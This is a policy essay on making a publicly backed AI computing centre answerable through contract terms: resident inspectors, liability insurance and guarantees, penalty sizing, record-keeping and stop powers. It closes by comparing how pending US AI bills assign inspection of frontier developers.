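The project proposed in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* would, like Intelsat, begin under a temporary agreement. Its members would replace that agreement within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Renegotiating after a few years was soon enough for satellites, but a project that could build AI more capable than people might make its most dangerous decisions before that agreement was replaced. A reader of the paper's online forum version warned that a project with many members would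 also struggle to keep the technology from spreading.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial arrangement, in which countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea would combine their national laboratories and AI firms into one public-private company that sells models worldwide. The main plan contains no safety regulator. Independent audits appear in an appendix about running each national branch as a public utility, an option each country could accept or reject.

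| Question | Forethought's project | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | The members, by a two-thirds vote | Undecided; perhaps a national commission |
| Who inspects? | The project checks its members' own training; no outside inspector for the project | Independent auditors, if a country chooses the utility model |
| Who pays for harm? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who can see the record? | Not covered | The public, for cost data under the utility model |
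| Who can order a stop? | Founding countries, through kill switches and votes on release | Planned closure if the company fails commercially; nothing specific to safety |

Tan and colleagues recognise that a company could capture its regulator, and suggest rotating the commissioners and publishing all cost data. Rotation would help prevent personal ties. However, a commission supervising a single national company would have even less basis for comparison than the American housing regulator, which supervised two companies.

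Their appendix also contains two pricing ideas that would have opposite effects on safety. In the first, the branch earns a fixed return on its equipment and passes its running costs on to customers. With €4 billion of equipment and a 7% return, it would earn €280 million whether it spent €10 million or €6 million on guards, so it would gain nothing by cutting them. In the second, the regulator compares the branch's cost per unit of output with that of similar companies and rewards the branch for being cheaper. The branch could then profit from the €4 million it saved on guards, like the private contractor in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model.

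## Terms that would keep a partnership answerable

The plans for multinational AI companies don't specify who would pay for harm and contain little about inspection. A government can settle both in a contract before it commits any money. Suppose a government is planning a national AI computing centre that will cost €4 billion. The project company borrows €3.4 billion from banks and raises €600 million from its sponsors. A cloud company supplies 40% of the sponsors' money, a construction group 20%, an investment fund 15% and the state 25%, or €150 million.

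The cloud company also runs the site, for a fee of €60 million a year. In a normal year the centre earns €900 million and spends €300 million on running costs and tax, including the safety measures in its contract. Of the remaining €600 million, it owes its lenders €460 million, so its ratio of cash to debt due is 1.30. The sponsors share the other €140 million. The state has only a quarter of the votes, so the other shareholders can outvote it on safety, and it needs written terms.

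### A draft term sheet

These terms rely on a public safety agency that doesn't promote the centre, fund it or hold the state's shares.

| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | The agency writes a standard for the building, the protection of customers' models and the screening of customers. It reviews the standard every year and after any serious incident. The company pays the first €10 million a year of the cost of changes, and the state pays the rest. Customers file a test plan before they train a very large model. |
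| Who inspects? | The agency appoints and pays ten resident inspectors. They can enter any room at any time and publish what they find, and the agency decides what to redact. An inspection never reduces the company's liability. |
| Who pays for harm? | The company buys €500 million of liability insurance. The private sponsors' parent companies guarantee another €1 billion, which outsiders can claim as well as the state. The company pays a penalty if it skips a required check. |
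| Who can see the record? | The company and its subcontractors keep access logs, incident reports and records of changes for five years. Inspectors and state auditors can read them. The state publishes the contract's safety terms. |
| Who can order a stop? | The company needs the agency's consent to cut security staff or replace the site's operator. Inspectors can stop a dangerous activity for seven days, and the agency can extend the stop to 90 days. |

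Governments already use versions of many of these terms, such as step-in rights for emergencies and GAO's access to contractors' financial records. The British government's standard PFI terms also specify who pays when the law changes.

### Keeping the standard up to date

The terms include a yearly review because long contracts quickly become outdated in fast-moving fields, as happened with British partnerships for specialised IT. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most powerful AI models, would also require an official to review its safety rules at least once a year.

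The contract caps the company's share of the cost of meeting rules that the agency writes later, because bidders would struggle to price an open-ended duty to comply. If the agency requires a separate network for every large customer and this costs €35 million, the company pays €10 million and the state pays €25 million. A drawback is that the finance ministry may press the agency to avoid rules that the state would have to pay for.

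A contract also can't refer to tests that nobody has invented. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules and found that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The standard can specify how quickly guards must detect a mock break-in, but not the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to train. The test plan is a weaker substitute, but inspectors can compare it with what the customer later does, even if nobody can yet be sure that the tests are the right ones.

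### Inspectors on the public payroll

The Edinburgh council relied on a certifier who didn't examine the walls, and the operator of the Morandi Bridge used a sister company to inspect it. In this project the agency chooses the inspectors, so the company can't narrow their task or replace them. Some Scottish councils were discouraged from inspecting by advice they received. The liability clause addresses that advice by preventing the company from arguing that an inspector should have noticed its mistake.

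Ten inspectors at €200,000 each and three mock break-ins at €1 million each would cost €5 million a year. The state could put five years' funding, €25 million, into a separate account when it signs the contract, so that a later government couldn't save money by cutting inspections in that period. That government could still leave posts empty, as the United States did on the board that oversees its nuclear weapons sites. Resident inspectors may also become too friendly with the engineers they see every day, so the agency should move them to other work every few years.

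### Insurance and guarantees

Suppose the centre has a 1% chance each year of a theft that does €10 billion of harm. Insurance and guarantees would cover €1.5 billion, and victims would have to rely on the company's assets or the state for the rest. The guarantees come from several parent companies because Carillion's collapse showed that a single company's guarantee can suddenly become worthless.

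The state could ask the parent companies to guarantee the other €9.5 billion as well as the insured amount. At a 1% risk, that would cost them about €95 million a year on average, nearly all of the €105 million a year that the private sponsors expect to receive from the centre, so no sensible sponsor would sign. A guarantee of €1 billion would cost them about €10 million a year on average, which they could charge to the project company.

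The smaller guarantee isn't enough by itself to make the company careful. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a company with few assets, that a yearly security programme costing €20 million halves the risk. The company, its insurer and the guarantors have at most €2.1 billion at stake, including the share capital, so the programme would reduce their expected losses by about €10.5 million, which is less than it costs. The contract therefore has to require the programme and penalise the company for skipping it, whether or not a theft follows.

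### How large the penalty has to be

If the company skips the programme for a year, it saves €20 million. Suppose the inspectors would notice one time in four. A penalty of €80 million would then cost the company €20 million on average, which only cancels the saving, so the penalty has to be higher than €80 million. In general, where S is the saving and p is the chance of detection, the penalty F has to satisfy:

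F > S / p

If the company also has to pay for the missed work once inspectors find out, it loses the €20 million saving too. A penalty above €60 million is then enough to keep its total loss above €80 million.

The next question is whether the company could pay. The table applies the British guidance's example limits for the cash ratio, 1.1 and 1.05.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Cash ratio after paying it | Consequence |
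|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | €40 million | 1.22 | The sponsors receive less |
| 1 in 4 | €80 million | 1.13 | The sponsors receive less |
| 1 in 5 | €100 million | 1.09 | Lenders can stop payments to sponsors |
| 1 in 10 | €200 million | 0.87 | The company can't pay its lenders from the year's income |

The company could pay a little over €80 million in a normal year. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine needed to deter a violation could bankrupt the centre, and a state that needs its machines would probably not collect it. Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed, so the agency would do better to spend another €5 million a year on inspection than to threaten a fine that nobody expects the state to collect.

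The penalty also has to fall on the firm that saves the money. The cloud company runs the site for a fixed fee, so it would keep the whole €20 million saving. If the project company paid an €80 million penalty, the cloud company would lose €32 million through its 40% share. With a one-in-four chance of detection, that is an average loss of €8 million. Metronet's shareholders had a similar reason to overcharge their own company.

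The project company could pass the penalty on to the cloud company, but the usual cap of about one year's fee would limit the claim to €60 million. The cloud company would pay that and bear 40% of the remaining €20 million, a total of €68 million. Its average loss would be €17 million, still less than it saved. The service contract therefore has to remove the cap when a firm deliberately skips a required check.

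Courts may limit the penalties a contract can impose. English courts, for example, won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A government could argue that preventing a €10 billion theft justifies an €80 million penalty, but a fine set in law would be less open to this challenge.

Legal fines can be too small, though. California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per day of a violation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Treating dollars and euros as equal, that fine would exceed €80 million only if the violation lasted more than 80 days and a court imposed the maximum.

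### Records in the subcontracts

Under PFI, safety records could be held by subcontractors, where the public body couldn't get them. Under these terms, each of the project company's subcontracts has to require the subcontractor to keep records and show them to inspectors, and each subcontractor has to put the same requirement in its contracts with the firms it hires. If the cloud company hires a guarding firm, the inspectors can read the guards' logs without asking the cloud company. The rule should also cover companies that rent capacity and resell it, since they know who the real customers are.

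Records are weaker evidence if the people who write them can also change them. The contract can require the site to copy its access logs to the agency every hour, so that a technician who later deletes the local copy leaves evidence. The copies won't show actions that the system never recorded. Inspectors also wouldn't see inside customers' models, and most developers would refuse to rent the machines if inspectors could.

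Publishing the safety terms would avoid the uncertainty over South Korea's shareholders' agreement. If the terms were public, a member of parliament would know that the agency can stop work and could ask the minister why it hadn't.

### The price of a stop

At Rocky Flats, the same department needed the weapons and oversaw safety. Under this contract, an agency that doesn't need the centre's output decides whether to stop work. But closing the whole site would still cost the centre about €2.5 million a day in lost income.

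A seven-day closure would cost about €17 million, which the sponsors could absorb. After 45 days the loss would be €111 million and the cash ratio would be 1.06, low enough for lenders to stop payments to the sponsors. After 90 days the loss would be €222 million, and the company couldn't pay its lenders from that year's income. A reserve account holding six months of debt payments, or €230 million, would cover the shortfall. Without a reserve, the agency might hesitate to order a long closure, knowing it could bankrupt the centre.

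Most stops could be much narrower than a full shutdown. If one customer's training run uses a tenth of the machines, stopping it costs about €250,000 a day. The contract should let inspectors halt one customer's work or close one hall, so that they don't have to choose between closing everything and doing nothing.

The company can challenge a stop in court, but the work stays halted until the judges decide. If they find that the agency had no reasonable grounds, the state pays the lost income. If the agency stops a customer's run, the customer could still take its model elsewhere, because the contract gives the agency no power over other sites.

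### What the terms would cost bidders

The security programme, insurance, guarantees and changes to the standard would cost the project company up to €50 million a year, about 6% of its income. Without these costs, the sponsors would share up to €190 million a year instead of €140 million. The difference would matter to bidders, but they could raise prices or ask for a larger public contribution to offset it.

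South Korea's two failed tenders suggest that other terms put bidders off more than safety duties do. Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* blamed burdensome conditions and the approaching change of government. The ministry reopened the tender under the same conditions in June 2025 and again received no bids, which the newspaper's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* attributed to heavy liability and uncertain profits. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reported complaints about state control, a clause that could force companies to buy back the state's shares, and the risk that the project company would become a public institution. None of these reports mentions a safety duty as a deterrent.

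This is weak evidence that safety terms are harmless. The reports don't describe the tenders' safety terms, which may have been too mild to matter. The ministry also changed its terms on control, the buy-back and Korean-made chips all at once, after the election, so nobody can tell which change brought in the one bidder.

Two of the complaints apply to this term sheet. Companies that objected to heavy liability would probably object to a large guarantee too. They also worried about becoming a public institution, which suggests they dislike disclosure, but publishing only the contract's safety terms would expose them less.

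The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia controlled by foreign cloud companies, reserve capacity for European firms and let governments spread their payments. The letter doesn't mention safety terms, but that shows little about what operators would accept, because many of the more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs the forum represents would be customers of the gigafactories rather than bidders.

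Bidders can price guards, encryption, insurance with a fixed limit and a known number of mock attacks, but not unlimited liability, a standard with no limit on the cost of changes, or uncompensated stops of any length. The limits in the term sheet turn some of these open-ended risks into costs that bidders can estimate, and leave the state with the remaining risk.

The size of the site is also uncertain. According to Money Today (2026), the Korean science ministry said in August 2026 that its figure of 15,000 chips was a planning target, and that it had chosen a joint venture partly to adapt to changing demand. The contract's safety terms should therefore expand as the site grows. If a centre doubles its chips, for example, the contract should require more inspections and a new check of its power supply and cooling.

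### When there is only one bidder

A sole bidder can refuse any term it doesn't like. South Korea had only one consortium to negotiate with, and few other companies were available. Financial News (2026) reported that NAVER Cloud, Kakao and NC AI, three large Korean technology firms, weren't considering applying for another place in the government's programme to build Korean AI models. The government had just dropped two of them from the programme, so their lack of interest may not reflect the programme's terms.

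A government negotiates better if it can do without the deal. South Korea also spent about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips of its own and chose NAVER Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to operate them, according to the OECD. The purchase shows that a state with money can own the chips itself and hire a company only to run them. The selection included on-site inspections, which at least those three firms accepted, though visits before a contract are easier to accept than inspectors who stay for years.

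If the government has no alternative to the partnership, it can publish non-negotiable safety terms before the tender and compromise on commercial terms. South Korea's ministry gave up its majority stake and the buy-back clause. A ministry in that position could offer the same concessions in exchange for resident inspectors.

After signing, the company still knows that the state can't easily replace it, so a threat to end the contract would be hard to believe if hospitals depended on its systems. Penalties that the company can afford and brief suspensions of part of the service are more credible threats. The state can also require the company to keep instructions that another firm could follow, and pay that firm to practise a handover once a year.

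### What a contract can't reach

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The centre can write safety terms into its rental agreements, but a developer that dislikes them can move to a private centre. If the terms raise the centre's prices by 6% and a careless developer leaves, the public site becomes safer, but the developer poses the same danger at the private one.

A general law would cover both buildings and remove the private centre's price advantage, which might make bidders more willing to accept the duties. If every large AI site had to admit the same inspectors and report the same incidents, it would matter much less whether the state owned 51%, 29% or nothing, though ownership would still affect who profits and who decides what the centre is for.

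Voluntary agreements are no substitute for legal requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders that AI companies' transparency commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only a law can require every company to accept them.

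A law can also set out how a government may stop a dangerous model. LawAI, a research institute, sees the improvised June 2026 order against Anthropic's models as a reason to pass such a law soon, whether or not the order was wise.

Gaps in a law can make safety duties depend again on who owns a project. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A federal project such as the Genesis Mission might therefore escape duties that a private laboratory doing the same work would have, much as the weapons plants escaped workplace safety law. The bill's duties also apply only to those who train a model or initiate its training, so they would not cover a centre that only rents out machines.

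If the invented centre trained a national model itself, it might still avoid the bill's strictest inspections. Those apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The centre earns about €2.7 billion in three years, so it would reach the revenue threshold only if the law treated the cloud company's 40% stake as control.

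A contract can be stricter than a general law, and it can take effect on the day the parties sign it. It can also cover details of one site that a general law would not mention, such as the locks on a particular hall. But the ministry that signed it can choose not to enforce it, and the duties end when the contract does. California already has a law in force, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

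### Inspection in the American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Anthropic has circulated a fourth, in draft, which Bot Mutiny describes in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The proposals differ most over who inspects.

| Proposal | Who inspects the developer | How the government could stop a model |
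|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | An organisation that the developer hires and the Commerce Department licenses | The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, or a final one for up to 90 days and renew it |
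| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the resident inspectors in the term sheet. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which could catch dangers that the EU's rules on marketed models might miss. The bill would include civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

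Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own inspectors, a weakness the bill tries to offset. Inspectors would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they approved turned out to be unsafe. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. GAO would report every year on whether the inspectors were still independent.

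Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour deadline but only requires evaluators to register. Developers may pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". A developer therefore can't pay for a particular result, but can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

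A public partner in the United States would also have to check how a new law affected its contract. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a federal agency used a contractual right to stop a model at a partnership's site because of such a risk, the company could argue that the Act didn't allow it. The agency might have to rely on an ordinary breach of contract instead.

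The contract can also require the centre to admit any inspector legally appointed to inspect one of its customers, since the inspector's right to work inside a developer may not extend to a site the developer rents. Under the contract, the stricter rule should apply wherever the law and the contract cover the same duty, so that a weak law doesn't lower the standard the company has already agreed to meet.
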